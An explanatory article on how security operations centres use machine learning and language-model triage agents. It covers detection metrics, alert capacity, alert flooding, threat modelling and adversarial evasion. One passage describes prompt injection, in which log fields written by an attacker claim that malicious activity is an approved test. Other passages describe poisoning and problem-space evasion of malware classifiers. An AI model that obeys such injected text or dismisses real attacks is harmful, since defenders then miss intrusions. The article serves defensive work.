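# Security operations centres and the technical robustness of AI used for cybersecurity monitoring

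## What a security operations centre does and where machine learning is used

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team, with its systems, that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks and responds to them. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), an annual poll by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, found that a typical SOC has ten full-time staff and that 79% of SOCs work around the clock. Ten people covering every hour of the week can put only two or three on shift at a time. They can read only a small fraction of the records that a large network produces, so software screens them first. Some of that software follows rules that a person wrote. A growing part of it uses machine learning, which derives its own rules from past examples, and some SOCs now also pass their alerts to language models. The technical robustness of these tools is how well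 they keep working when the network changes or an attacker tries to mislead them.

### One intrusion, from telemetry to response

Hubbard's *The Augmented Analyst* divides the work of a SOC into collection, detection, triage, investigation and response. A break-in at a large US federal agency in July 2024 involved all five. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helped with the response and described the incident in *CISA Shares Lessons Learned from an Incident Response Engagement*, published in September 2025.

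The attackers broke in on 11 July through a GeoServer, a machine that publishes map data to the internet, using a software flaw that had been public for eleven days. Web logs recorded the requests they had sent while looking for a weakness, and logs on the compromised computer recorded the scanning program they later uploaded to map the internal network. Records that computers, networks and applications produce about their own activity are called telemetry.

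Two systems turn telemetry into alerts. Security information and event management (SIEM) gathers logs from across the organisation, makes them searchable and checks them against rules and a baseline of normal activity. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on individual computers, where it records activity, detects attacks and can disconnect the machine from the network. SIEM covers only the systems that send it logs, and EDR covers only the computers it is installed on. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) gives the example of an organisation that collects logs from ten of its twelve directory servers, the machines that manage user accounts, and so misses events on the other two. The US agency had a worse gap in its coverage, a web server with no endpoint protection, which the attackers passed through on their way to a database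 server.

A detector is any rule or trained model that turns telemetry or a file into an alert or a score. One detector at the agency, the EDR software on the GeoServer, raised an alert on 15 July, four days into the attack. It had detected a tool that the attackers were using to relay their traffic into the internal network, but nobody in the SOC noticed the alert. The attackers kept scanning, and on 24 July they broke into a second GeoServer through the same flaw.

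On 31 July the EDR software flagged a file on the database server as suspected malware, and more alerts followed from the same machine. This time the staff did triage, the first review of an alert, in which they either dismiss it or escalate it to an analyst. They escalated the alerts, and the investigation led back to the first GeoServer. On 1 August the agency used its EDR tool to contain the intrusion, then asked CISA to check whether the attackers still had access. That work started slowly because the agency could not give CISA remote access to the SIEM and had to put the installation of CISA's EDR software through a change-control board.

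People carried out the response in this case. Many organisations also have a security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platform, which runs a prepared playbook when a given event occurs. The playbook may quarantine a computer, block traffic or revoke a password. When the platform takes such a step without a person's approval, this is called automated response, and a detection error can interrupt service. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly configured platform may treat regular user behaviour as an incident and isolate the user's machine.

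Trained models are also only one of the ways a SOC learns of an attack. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), 86% of respondents said that endpoint alerts trigger a response, 78% named automated SIEM alerts and 77% named reports from users. A user who calls the help desk about a strange e-mail can also be wrong, but for different reasons than the software.

### Four uses of machine learning

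Most research on machine learning in SOCs concerns the detection stage. *Exploring the Role of Artificial Intelligence in Enhancing Security Operations* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 189 papers published between 2017 and 2023 and found that 65% dealt with detection. It also found that 88% used models that do not explain how they reach a result, and that the field relies heavily on proprietary datasets, which outsiders cannot use to repeat a test. The review ends just as language models were arriving, so it covers little of the last of the four uses below.

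**File classifiers** predict whether a file is malicious. They take measurements of the file, such as its size, its structure and the system functions it calls, and output a score. *EMBER2024* (2025), a version of the long-running public dataset *EMBER*, contains such measurements and labels for more than 3.2 million malicious and benign files in six formats, with a separate challenge set of evasive malware. Classifiers typically miss new or disguised malware that resembles nothing in their training data. A typical false alarm is an unusual but legitimate program, such as an installer that compresses its contents much as malware does. Classifiers also have no file to assess when an attacker uses only tools already built into the operating system, a practice known as living off the land. The intruders at the US agency did part of their work this way.

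**Network anomaly detectors** examine traffic and report what looks unfamiliar. The SANS Institute teaches an example that monitors the network port reserved for DNS, the service that translates names into network addresses. Attackers like this port because firewalls commonly leave it open. The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input and then rebuild it. Engineers train it on the first eight bytes of past DNS streams, so it rebuilds DNS traffic well and other traffic badly. The software compares each new stream's original bytes with the rebuilt ones and raises an alert when the difference passes a set limit. A major advantage of such a detector is that it needs no examples of attacks. But because it measures how unfamiliar traffic is, not whether it is hostile, it will raise a false alarm when a new product uses the port in an odd way and miss an attacker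 who sends well-formed DNS messages.

**User-behaviour models** apply the same idea to people and accounts. They use a history of log-ins, commands and files opened to score how far today's activity departs from that account's habits or from those of similar accounts. This makes them well suited to detecting living off the land, where the program may be legitimate and only its use by this account at this hour is unusual. False alarms typically occur when an employee changes jobs, travels or works through the night before a deadline. The models typically miss an intruder who has a stolen password and stays within the account owner's routine.

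**Triage agents** take over from the other three. A triage agent is a language model that receives an alert, searches telemetry with tools and decides whether to dismiss the alert or escalate it, usually with a written explanation. Given the neglected alert of 15 July, an agent could have pulled up the recent activity on the GeoServer, looked for the same tool on other machines and passed the case to a person within minutes. The characteristic error is a wrong conclusion in fluent prose. It is more serious when the agent dismisses a real attack, because a person may never look at the dismissed alert. Crowley describes the danger as "confident, well-formatted output that no one has the expertise to challenge". How often current models make this error is an empirical question.

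### Counting the errors

All four uses end in a decision to flag something or leave it alone, and the same few counts measure how good those decisions are. In an invented example, a file classifier examines 1,000 files, of which 50 are malicious.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real attacks that the detector flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that it flags, here 19 of 950, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged events that are real attacks, here 40 of 59, or about 68%. Precision affects analysts most directly, because it determines how often an alert they open is a false alarm. Accuracy, the share of all events classified correctly, is of little use here because a classifier that never flagged anything would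 score 95%.

The classifier produces only a score, and the SOC chooses the threshold score at which to raise an alert. Lowering the threshold makes the detector flag more files, both malicious and harmless. In the example, a lower threshold might catch 45 of the malicious files and flag 95 of the harmless ones, which raises recall to 90% but also raises the false-positive rate to 10% and cuts precision to 32%. A recall figure is therefore meaningful only alongside the false-positive rate at the same threshold. Precision also depends on the share of attacks among all events, which on a live network is far below the one in twenty assumed here.

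### Drift, evasion, poisoning and prompt injection

Robustness is how well a tool keeps its measured performance when its inputs change, whether by accident or because an attacker altered them. If a detector has a recall of 80% in the vendor's test and 50% on the customer's network six months later, the remedy depends on what changed between the two measurements.

Drift is change over time in the data a detector sees, or in how that data relates to the correct label. For example, if a company moved its staff to new remote-access software, every log-in would arrive from an unfamiliar address, and the user-behaviour model would raise false alerts about half the workforce. The Australian Signals Directorate treats drift as a permanent condition, and says staff must keep retuning a SIEM because the environment, the product and the threats all continue to change.

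The usual reference on deliberate manipulation is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to the OECD's summary, it covers evasion and poisoning for predictive models, and adds prompt injection for generative ones.

- Evasion means altering an attack so that an already trained detector misses it. A malware author might add harmless content to a program until its score drops below the threshold. At the US agency, CISA found files that probably belonged to a publicly available evasion tool, which the intruders had put in place for possible use.
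- Poisoning means manipulating the data or feedback from which a detector learns. An intruder who raises the volume of stolen data a little each week may teach a model that retrains on recent traffic to accept the final volume as normal.
- Prompt injection is text placed in data that a language model reads, written so that the model treats it as an instruction or a trusted statement. Attackers control some of what ends up in a log, such as the name a program gives itself when it contacts a web server. If that field claims that the activity is an approved security test, a triage agent may believe it.

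Accidental and deliberate changes to a detector's inputs are not always clearly distinct. When criminals move to a new family of malware, they change the inputs, though perhaps without thinking of that particular detector. The distinction still matters for testing, because running a detector on later data can estimate the effect of drift, but that data may never contain the failures that an opponent will find by searching for the weakest point.

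### Why security is a hard case for machine learning

Three properties of security monitoring make these problems worse than they are in a task like reading handwritten postcodes, though spam filtering and card fraud detection share these properties to some degree. First, attacks are rare, so a model has few real examples to learn from, and even a low false-positive rate can produce many more false alarms than real detections.

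Another is that the correct labels arrive late, if at all. The intrusion at the US agency went unrecognised for three weeks. A model retrained on the agency's telemetry at the end of July, on the assumption that weeks with no known intrusion had none, would have learned to treat the intruders' activity as normal. Even afterwards, CISA could not recover most of the suspicious files on the first GeoServer to confirm what they were. An alert that nobody investigates never gets a reliable label, and the share of alerts that go uninvestigated is uncertain. IT-Online's *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored* (2026) reports an average of 28%, from a survey for the vendor Prophet Security, while ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC, but trust is still lacking* reports 55%, from a survey by the vendor Dropzone AI. Both vendors sell software that investigates alerts,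 so they have a reason to publish a high number.

The last property is that attackers adapt. During one operation, the intruders at the agency tried at least two built-in system tools on the database server before they transferred their file with another. A detector's performance against past attackers therefore may not hold against future ones, who can practise evading it if it is well known.

### How far SOCs have adopted these tools

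The most useful adoption figures come from the SANS surveys. Vendors sponsor them, but a SANS instructor writes them and they describe their samples. In the 2026 survey of 444 respondents, Crowley found that 79% use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% use them in a defined workflow and 43% use them informally. Informal use was 40% in Crowley's 2025 survey. In 2026, 38% used vendors' products without customising them, 31% customised them and 20% built their own. This matters for robustness because a SOC that runs a product as delivered depends on tests that others ran on a different network.

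Satisfaction lagged behind use, at least in 2025. Respondents that year gave generative language tools 2 points out of 4, near the bottom of the list, and EDR more than 3, the highest score. These scores do not measure satisfaction with machine learning as a whole, because EDR products commonly contain trained classifiers and respondents were probably rating what they recognise as AI. The adoption figures are unclear in the same way, since they may miss a model inside an older product and count an analyst who occasionally consults a chatbot.

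A separate SANS survey of 536 practitioners, which covers security teams in general, had similar results. Infosecurity Magazine's *SANS Warns of AI Governance Gap as Use by Security Teams Surges* reports that 78% of organisations used AI in their cybersecurity strategy in 2026, up from 50% in 2025. Over the same year, the share reporting significant shortcomings in detection and response rose from 45% to 63%. Academic evidence is limited. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in SOC Operations* (Boughton and Reid, 2025) surveyed 58 professionals, recruited largely through LinkedIn, and excluded language models. It found that 68% worked in organisations with at least one AI tool. Threat detection and triage was the most common use (82%), ahead of network traffic analysis (71%) and behavioural patterns (64%). Only 19% highly trusted the tools' recommendations.

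Nearly all the evidence on the use of language-model agents comes from vendors' surveys, which disagree. Prophet Security's survey of 250 professionals, reported by IT-Online, found 40% using AI in daily SOC work in August 2026 and another 56% evaluating or piloting it. Dropzone AI's figure for full production use was 39%, though ITPro gives no sample size. Strike48, a start-up, polled 534 security and IT leaders. Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows* reports that 74% of them had deployed agents in their SOC, up from 36% in May 2026. Deployment could have doubled within months, but a looser definition of an agent would produce the same increase. In the Strike48 poll, only 30% let agents act with high or full autonomy, and 47% had people carry out or approve each action.

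## Setting the alarm threshold to what analysts can handle

As long as people review a detector's alerts, their working hours limit how many false alarms a SOC can tolerate. A SOC can work out that limit before buying a detector if it knows roughly how many events its network produces, how many of them are likely to be attacks, and how many alerts its staff can review in a day.

### The base-rate argument

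Suppose a detector examines *N* events, and a share *p* of them are attacks. If its recall is *r*, it flags *N* × *p* × *r* attacks. If its false-positive rate is *f*, it also flags *N* × (1 − *p*) × *f* harmless events. Dividing the flagged attacks by all flagged events gives the precision, and *N* cancels out:

precision = (*p* × *r*) / (*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

On a live network *p* is tiny, so 1 − *p* is almost 1 and precision depends on how *p* × *r* compares with *f*. If one event in a million is an attack, a false-positive rate of one in a million means that at least half of all alerts are false. People tend to judge a positive result by the quality of the test and forget how rare the condition is. Statisticians call this mistake the base-rate fallacy.

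Axelsson applied this to security monitoring in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small site whose computers write a million log records a day, including ten from each of two intrusions. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, precision is 66% with perfect recall and 58% with 70% recall. Raising the false-positive rate to 1 in 1,000 reduces precision far more, to about 2% even with perfect recall.

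Axelsson doubted that anyone would still respond to such alarms. He knew of no experiments on security staff, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships, and judged that most people would stop trusting a device whose alarms were false half the time. In published tests, several detectors had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times higher than his target. A few came close, but he suspected that the most ambitious test had overstated its detectors' performance, because the attacks changed between training and testing while the ordinary traffic did not. Those detectors are long obsolete, but the arithmetic still applies. Axelsson expected the problem to get worse, since faster computers produce more records and intrusions were unlikely to increase as fast.

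One weakness of the argument is that it treats every event as a separate chance to catch or miss an attack. An intrusion usually leaves several traces, and the SOC needs to notice only one. If an intrusion produces five events and the detector has an independent 50% chance of catching each, it will catch at least one of them 97% of the time. A SOC can therefore accept lower recall per event in return for fewer false alarms. Detections are seldom independent, though, because an attacker who has found a way past the detector will probably use it at every step.

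### A capacity calculation

In an illustrative case, a company's network produces 10 million events a day, of which 10 are malicious. A detector with 90% recall flags 9 of them. A false-positive rate of just 0.1% adds about 10,000 false alarms a day.

Twelve analysts who each spend six hours a day on alerts, at three alerts an hour, can handle 216 alerts a day. (Twelve is a large team. The most common size for a fully staffed SOC in Crowley's 2025 survey was two to ten people.) After the 9 real alerts, they have time for 207 false ones. Dividing 207 by the number of harmless events gives the highest false-positive rate the team can handle, about 0.002%, which is one-fiftieth of the original rate.

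| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Precision | Alerts left unread | Attacks reviewed, if analysts pick alerts at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.09% | 9,793 | 0.2 of 10 |
| 0.002% | 207 | 4% | 0 | 9 of 10 |
| 0.004% | 414 | 2% | 207 | 4.6 of 10 |

In the last row, the false-positive rate doubles, for instance because the company installs software that is new to the detector. About 207 alerts a day then go unread, including those for roughly half the flagged attacks. The detector's recall is still 90%, so testing the detector alone would not reveal the problem.

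For simplicity, the table holds recall at 90%. A real detector would lose recall, possibly most of it, as the SOC raised the threshold to cut the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.002%. A vendor's claim of 90% recall at a false-positive rate of 0.1% is therefore of little use to this company, which needs to know the recall at 0.002%. If that is 30%, the company can accept it, hire more analysts or find a faster way to review alerts, such as a triage agent.

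Analysts also misjudge some of the alerts they do review. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) describes a field study in which 12 SOC employees judged actual alarms from their own network and were right in 83% of cases. That figure covers true and false alarms together, but if it held for true alarms alone, analysts would recognise seven or eight of the nine flagged attacks.

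### Why accuracy and area under the curve mislead

Accuracy is an even more misleading measure when attacks are this rare. The detector in the first row of the table is 99.9% accurate, but one that never raised an alert would be 99.9999% accurate.

Researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless event, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. But AUROC gives weight to thresholds that no SOC could use. The company in the example can handle a false-positive rate of at most 0.002%, which is the leftmost fifty-thousandth of the curve's horizontal axis.

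A detector with a higher AUROC can be less useful to analysts, as two invented examples show. Detector A scores all ten attacks just below the most suspicious 0.1% of harmless events. Its AUROC is 0.999, but analysts would have to work through about 10,000 false alarms before reaching the first attack. Detector B scores six attacks above every harmless event and gives the other four random scores. Its AUROC is only about 0.8, yet it would find six attacks with hardly any false alarms.

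AUROC is more informative for rankings of alerts than for rankings of raw events, because analysts can read a larger share of the alerts. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test a method that scores each alert by its context. An alert scores higher if the rule behind it is severe or seldom fires, if the same machine has recently produced many alerts or several different kinds, and if the timing is irregular, since scheduled tasks cause many false alarms. Analysts read from the top of the list until they run out of time, so the threshold depends on how many alerts they can handle.

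The combined score had a mean AUROC of 0.92 across eight datasets from one company network and four test networks, compared with 0.72 for ranking by severity alone. This is a considerable improvement for a method that needs no training data. But a SOC would also want to know how many real attacks it would find within the number of alerts it can read, which an average AUROC doesn't measure. Uetz and colleagues also assume that every alert takes the same time to review, which they concede may be too simple.

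### What analysts count as a false positive

The best-known study of false alarms in SOCs is *99% False Positives*, by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022). They first surveyed 20 practitioners. Fourteen agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and 12 agreed that the number of alerts from most intrusion-detection systems is overwhelming. They then interviewed 21 people in seven SOCs. The number in the title comes from one interviewee, a lead analyst who said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives".

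Alahmadi and colleagues found that most of these alarms were not errors by the tool. Interviewees distinguished false alarms, where no security event took place, from what one called benign triggers, where the rule matched what it was meant to match but the activity had a legitimate business reason. For example, a rule may correctly report an outdated version of Java on a machine whose owner has decided to keep it. In one SOC, a flood of unusual network traffic came from a new security tool. Nobody had told the analysts about the installation, although the networking team sat next to them.

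This distinction matters because a SOC can rewrite a bad rule or retrain a bad model, but it can recognise a benign trigger only if it knows what is normal for its own organisation. A vendor may count a benign trigger as a correct detection, but the SOC has to count it as a false alarm in the capacity calculation because it still takes up an analyst's time.

Alahmadi and colleagues recruited a small sample through their own contacts. Five of the seven SOCs were in the UK and five were in the security sector, so the study cannot establish how common false alarms are elsewhere. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless treats the 99% in the study's title as a measurement, citing it for false-positive rates "approaching 99%". Even taken at face value, the analyst's remark means that only 1% of alarms are real (a precision of 1%), whereas a false-positive rate of 99% would mean that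 the tools flagged nearly every harmless event on the network.

### How many alerts SOCs receive

Actual measurements are rare because SOCs seldom share their data. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, gives the most detailed ones, based on 115 million network alerts from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The center's nine-member SOC received about 25,000 network alerts a day between December 2020 and July 2022. Software automatically blocked the sources of 45% of them, which left nearly 14,000 a day. Nine people working at the pace of the illustrative analysts would get through 162 a day.

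Yang and colleagues then sorted the alerts from that period by cause. Benign triggers made up 49%, and another 27% came from failed attacks, mostly automated scans. They could not explain 24%. Only 0.01%, or 1,114 alerts, belonged to successful attacks, and a single compromised database server seems to have produced nearly all of those. The share of alerts that are real is therefore a poor guide to how many attacks a SOC catches. Network alerts failed to reveal 4 of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022, even though the SOC had far too many alerts. The centre deliberately keeps parts of its network open to outside researchers, so a company behind a strict firewall would probably see fewer scans.

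Surveys from 2026 give very different daily alert volumes. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026) reports a median of roughly 100 alerts a day per organisation and a mean near 1,000. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports an average of 4,330, from a study sponsored by the vendor Crogl. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of language models in SOCs, notes that there is no standard benchmark for alert volume and that published figures range from a few hundred to well over ten thousand.

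Some of this spread reflects the size of the organisations, but respondents to the different surveys can hardly have meant the same thing by an investigation. In the Crogl study, seven people investigate 37% of the 4,330 alerts, or about 229 each, which allows about two minutes per alert in an eight-hour day. Prophet's respondents reported a median of about 45 minutes for a thorough investigation. If the twelve analysts in the example needed that long, they could handle only 96 alerts a day, and the false-positive rate they could handle would drop below 0.001%.

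The SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), sponsored by the vendor TandemTrace, similarly calculates that 4,500 daily alerts, at 10 minutes each, would occupy nearly 94 analysts. The arithmetic is correct, but the calculation treats the number of alerts as fixed, when a SOC can reduce it by raising thresholds and fixing rules.

There is less doubt that SOCs fall behind on alerts. In a Dropzone AI survey covered by ITPro, only 2% of organisations said they fully investigate every alert. *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (Expert Insights, 2026) reports that 60% of the 250 respondents to Prophet's survey said an uninvestigated alert had later become a material incident. Both figures come from vendors, but they are consistent with the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), which found that false positives remain the leading operational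 burden.

### Deliberate alert flooding

An attacker can exploit the capacity limit by setting off false alarms. In the illustrative company, 2,000 extra alerts would bring the daily total to 2,216. Analysts who picked alerts at random would review about a tenth of them, including, on average, fewer than one of the nine flagged attacks.

*Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) presents a mathematical model of an IDoS attack. Fake and real attacks arrive in sequence, and an operator who has longer to inspect an alert is more likely to judge it correctly. Huang and Zhu found that risk was lowest when software highlighted only some of the alerts and let the operator ignore the rest, because reviewing a few alerts carefully reduced risk more than rushing through many. The result depends on their assumptions about human attention, which they tested by simulation.

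Rammurthy, who runs the security vendor eScan, describes a slower version in an opinion piece. The attacker triggers false alerts for weeks, until the staff stop trusting the system, and then begins the real attack. Neither source documents a case of this happening, but accidental floods are well documented. The SOC that Yang and colleagues studied had surges when a new botnet scanned the network in 2018 and when attackers searched for a newly published software flaw in early 2022. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026) argues that such surges cause the most consequential failures, which is a reason to set the threshold so that a normal day leaves some capacity free.

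Grouping alerts is the easiest defence. The compromised database server in Illinois produced 1,100 alerts in under four hours, and software that grouped alerts by machine would have shown analysts one case. Such a flood is also easy to notice, since the average machine there produced 0.14 alerts in four hours. But grouping can destroy evidence. The SOC's monitoring tool combined each attacker's scans into a single alert without listing the machines scanned, so Yang and colleagues could at first identify the target in only 52% of alerts. The grouped case should therefore keep the details of every alert in it.

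A SOC can also limit how many alerts any one source may add to the queue. This works poorly if the source is an internet address, because attackers have many. The Illinois SOC blocked more than 700,000 attacking addresses, and about three-quarters of attackers' addresses were active on only one day. A limit per internal machine or account is harder to get around, but the real attack may involve the same machine as the decoys, so the SOC should add the excess alerts to that machine's case instead of discarding them.

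Finally, a SOC can reserve some of its capacity for severe alerts, say 60 of the 216 daily reviews, so that a flood of minor alerts cannot use it up. This depends on accurate severity labels, and the AUROC of 0.72 that Uetz and colleagues found for severity alone suggests that the labels are often wrong. The Hacker News (2026) describes cloud misconfigurations that are mostly rated low severity, although attackers have repeatedly exploited them once inside. An attacker may also be able to trigger severe alerts as decoys, and Huang and Zhu consider priority tiers insufficient against someone who plans the flood with them in mind. As a precaution, the SOC can also review a fixed number of alerts each day drawn at random from the rest of the queue. An attacker cannot predict which alerts will be drawn, and over several weeks the sample gives the SOC a rough estimate of how many attacks are in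 the alerts it does not review.

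## Deciding what an attacker can see and change

Most defences, such as reserving review time for severe alerts, depend on assumptions about what the attacker knows or controls. A threat model records those assumptions so that the people who buy, test and run a tool all prepare for the same attacker. Each tool needs its own threat model, because an attacker who can test malware against an endpoint product on their own computer may be unable to test traffic against a network detector that a company trained on its own data.

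### Writing the threat model

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues has names for most of the entries. It classifies attacks by the stage of learning at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that a threat model should also estimate costs for both attacker and defender. A SOC can combine the taxonomy with these cost estimates in five steps.

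1. Write the goal as something that would happen to the organisation, such as "an intruder copies the customer database and no analyst opens an alert that day". Then note what the attacker would have to do to the tool. An integrity violation makes the tool give the answer the attacker wants, as evasion does. An availability breakdown stops people from using the tool in time, as an alert flood can. A privacy compromise extracts information about the model or its training data. Sometimes the attacker needs none of these, as when nobody noticed the US agency's first alert.
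2. List what the attacker knows about each part of the tool, including its measurements, algorithm, training data and threshold, and any rules that run before or after the model. NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker knows everything, black-box if they know little or nothing, and gray-box if they are somewhere in between. Apruzzese and colleagues found that researchers use these labels inconsistently, and that one paper's gray-box attacker matched another's white-box attacker. They recommend stating whether the attacker has perfect, limited or zero knowledge of each component.
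3. Record what the attacker can learn from the tool's verdicts. NIST uses the term query access for the ability to submit inputs and receive the model's predictions. The entry should say whether the attacker gets a score or only a yes or no, how quickly, how many times, and whether the defender would notice the attempts.
4. Go through the input fields and mark those the attacker can write. NIST calls this testing data control, where "testing data" means whatever the deployed model examines. If the tool learns from recent telemetry or from analysts' decisions, the attacker may also have training data control, and the entry should say whether they can influence the labels too. Model control and source code control mainly concern the tool's suppliers and anyone who breaks into them.
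5. Estimate the attacker's budget in money, skilled labour and time, and the risk of getting caught that they would accept.

Researchers often measure an attacker's effort by the number of queries, which can be misleading. Apruzzese and colleagues analysed a 2021 competition in which contestants altered ten phishing pages, fake web pages built to steal passwords, so that they looked the same but evaded seven detectors. Four teams succeeded completely. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, needed only 320 queries but took 42 days. One person working alone needed 608 queries and finished on day 12. Another team made 9,982 queries, probably with a mostly automated method. The 42 days overstate the winners' effort, since they deliberately waited to see how others did, but the number of queries is still a poor guide to who worked hardest.

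### Who writes each field

The fourth step takes the most work, because a single log entry often combines text from the attacker with facts that the defender's systems recorded. The table below covers six common inputs. In it, "forge" includes choosing misleading content that a system then records accurately. A compromise begins when the attacker can run commands on one of the organisation's machines or use one of its accounts. Products differ, so a SOC should check each row against its own systems.

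| Input | Who writes it | What an attacker can forge before a compromise | What an attacker can forge afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| File contents | Whoever made the file | Everything, as long as the file still works | The same, plus legitimate programs on machines the attacker controls |
| Web request fields | The visitor's software writes the requested address, browser name and form contents; the server adds the time and the connecting address | Everything the visitor's software writes; the attacker can also connect through someone else's machine | With administrator rights on the server, the server's entries too |
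| Attempted usernames | Whoever tries to log in | Any text the log-in page accepts | The same, plus successful log-ins with stolen accounts |
| Network timing | A sensor records when packets arrive | The delays between the attacker's own packets, within the limits of the network | The same for traffic from any machine the attacker controls |
| Process records | The operating system or EDR software | Very little, except the name of a file that a user might open | Program names and commands; with administrator rights, possibly the records themselves |
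| Cloud audit logs | The cloud provider | Very little, except details of failed log-ins, if the provider records them | Names and settings of anything the stolen account can create; with administrator rights, the attacker may also stop some logging or delete stored copies |

Process records and cloud audit logs are the hardest to forge from outside, so they are useful for checking the other fields. For example, if a web request appears to come from an approved scanning tool, an analyst can look for the process record of that scan on the security team's own machine. After a compromise, the SIEM's copy of a log is more reliable than the original, because an intruder who takes over a server may be able to rewrite its log but cannot change entries that have already reached the SIEM without breaking into that as well.

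Free-text fields such as usernames and browser names can also carry prompt injection. The same field can be dangerous to a tool that uses a language model but harmless to a numerical detector that ignores the text.

### Changing the numbers and changing the file

An attacker who controls a field does not necessarily control the features, which are the numbers a model calculates from it. Researchers can test a file classifier with a feature-space attack, in which they change the features directly. A real attacker needs a file that produces the changed features and still runs. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) worked out how feature-space attacks relate to attacks that use real files.

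They write *φ* for the calculation that turns a real object *z*, such as a file or a traffic flow, into its features *x*. A feature-space attack looks for a change *δ* that makes the model classify *x* + *δ* as harmless. The attacker usually cannot run *φ* backwards to find an object with those features, and there may be no such object. Instead they apply some transformation *T* to the real object, and get

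*φ*(*T*(*z*)) = *x* + *δ* + *η*

where *η* stands for side-effect features, the additional changes needed to keep the object valid and realistic. They can push the score in either direction.

Suppose malware sends stolen data in ten packets totalling 5,000 bytes, and the detector flags the average packet size of 500 bytes as suspicious. A researcher working in feature space could change 500 to 300 and leave the other features unchanged. The attacker could reach the same average by adding ten packets of 100 bytes each, but the flow would then have 20 packets and 6,000 bytes, and either change might raise the detector's score again.

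Pierazzi and colleagues say that anyone designing a problem-space attack, one on the real object, should define four constraints:

- Available transformations are the changes the attacker is able to make. The malware can add packets, but it cannot drop the ones that carry the data.
- Preserved semantics means that the altered object still does its job, which researchers check with automated tests. The receiving server has to recover the stolen data despite the padding.
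- Plausibility means that the object looks ordinary to a person who inspects it.
- Robustness to preprocessing means that the change survives processing that does not involve machine learning. A sensor that removed padding before measuring packets would defeat the attack.

They also prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists within the same realistic limits. A tool is therefore safe from altered files if no realistic change to the features can fool it, though failing to find such a change does not prove that none exists. A successful feature-space attack does not by itself show that a real attack exists. The tester also has to build the altered file and run it, unless they know how to change every feature independently, as they can with the pixels of an image. A SOC that receives a vendor's robustness figures should ask which kind of attack the vendor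 tested.

Such attacks are feasible for at least some software. Pierazzi and colleagues automatically added code from harmless Android apps to malicious ones and evaded both DREBIN, a well-known malware classifier, and a version hardened against evasion. Modifying each app took a few minutes on average. The experiment assumed the worst case, in which the attacker has perfect knowledge of the classifier.

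*DroidBreaker* (2026), a later study of attacks on Android malware detectors, argues that the last two constraints should not be strict requirements. It argues that no machine-learning malware detector has implemented the supposedly trivial preprocessing, and that earlier work never tested its notion of plausibility empirically. For a SOC, whether these constraints apply depends on the tool. If software allows or blocks a file without human review, the attacker has no reason to make the file look natural, and the threat model should not assume that they will. The threat model should count preprocessing as an obstacle only if the product performs it.

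### Cheaper methods than gradients

Many attacks in the research literature use gradients. A gradient shows which small changes to a model's inputs would lower its score fastest, and computing it exactly requires the model's internal parameters. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that practical attackers rarely compute gradients, because they can reach their goals with less effort and because the model is only one part of the system they have to get past.

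Facebook's spam defences look first for automated activity, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual behaviour, and finally at the content of a post. Spammers usually can't tell which layer blocked them. Research papers tend to model only the last layer and assume that the attacker sees its decision.

To study real attackers, Apruzzese and colleagues examined web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain in July 2022. They went through about 4,600 of the 9,174 pages before finding 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool the model. The tricks were simple. Twenty-five pages changed the style of the company's name, 23 blurred its logo and 20 used cropping, and some pages combined several methods. Phishers have used similar tricks against text-recognition software for decades.

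This sample is limited because it contains only pages that left the detector uncertain. It would exclude a page that fooled the detector completely, as a well-optimised attack would aim to do. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot establish how an attacker made a given page without asking the attacker. When they presented the work in 2023, their answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)". They argue that simple methods work and cost less, which is plausible but does not rule out gradient-based attacks. A survey of practitioners, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), found cases of evasion and poisoning, though fewer than ordinary security incidents.

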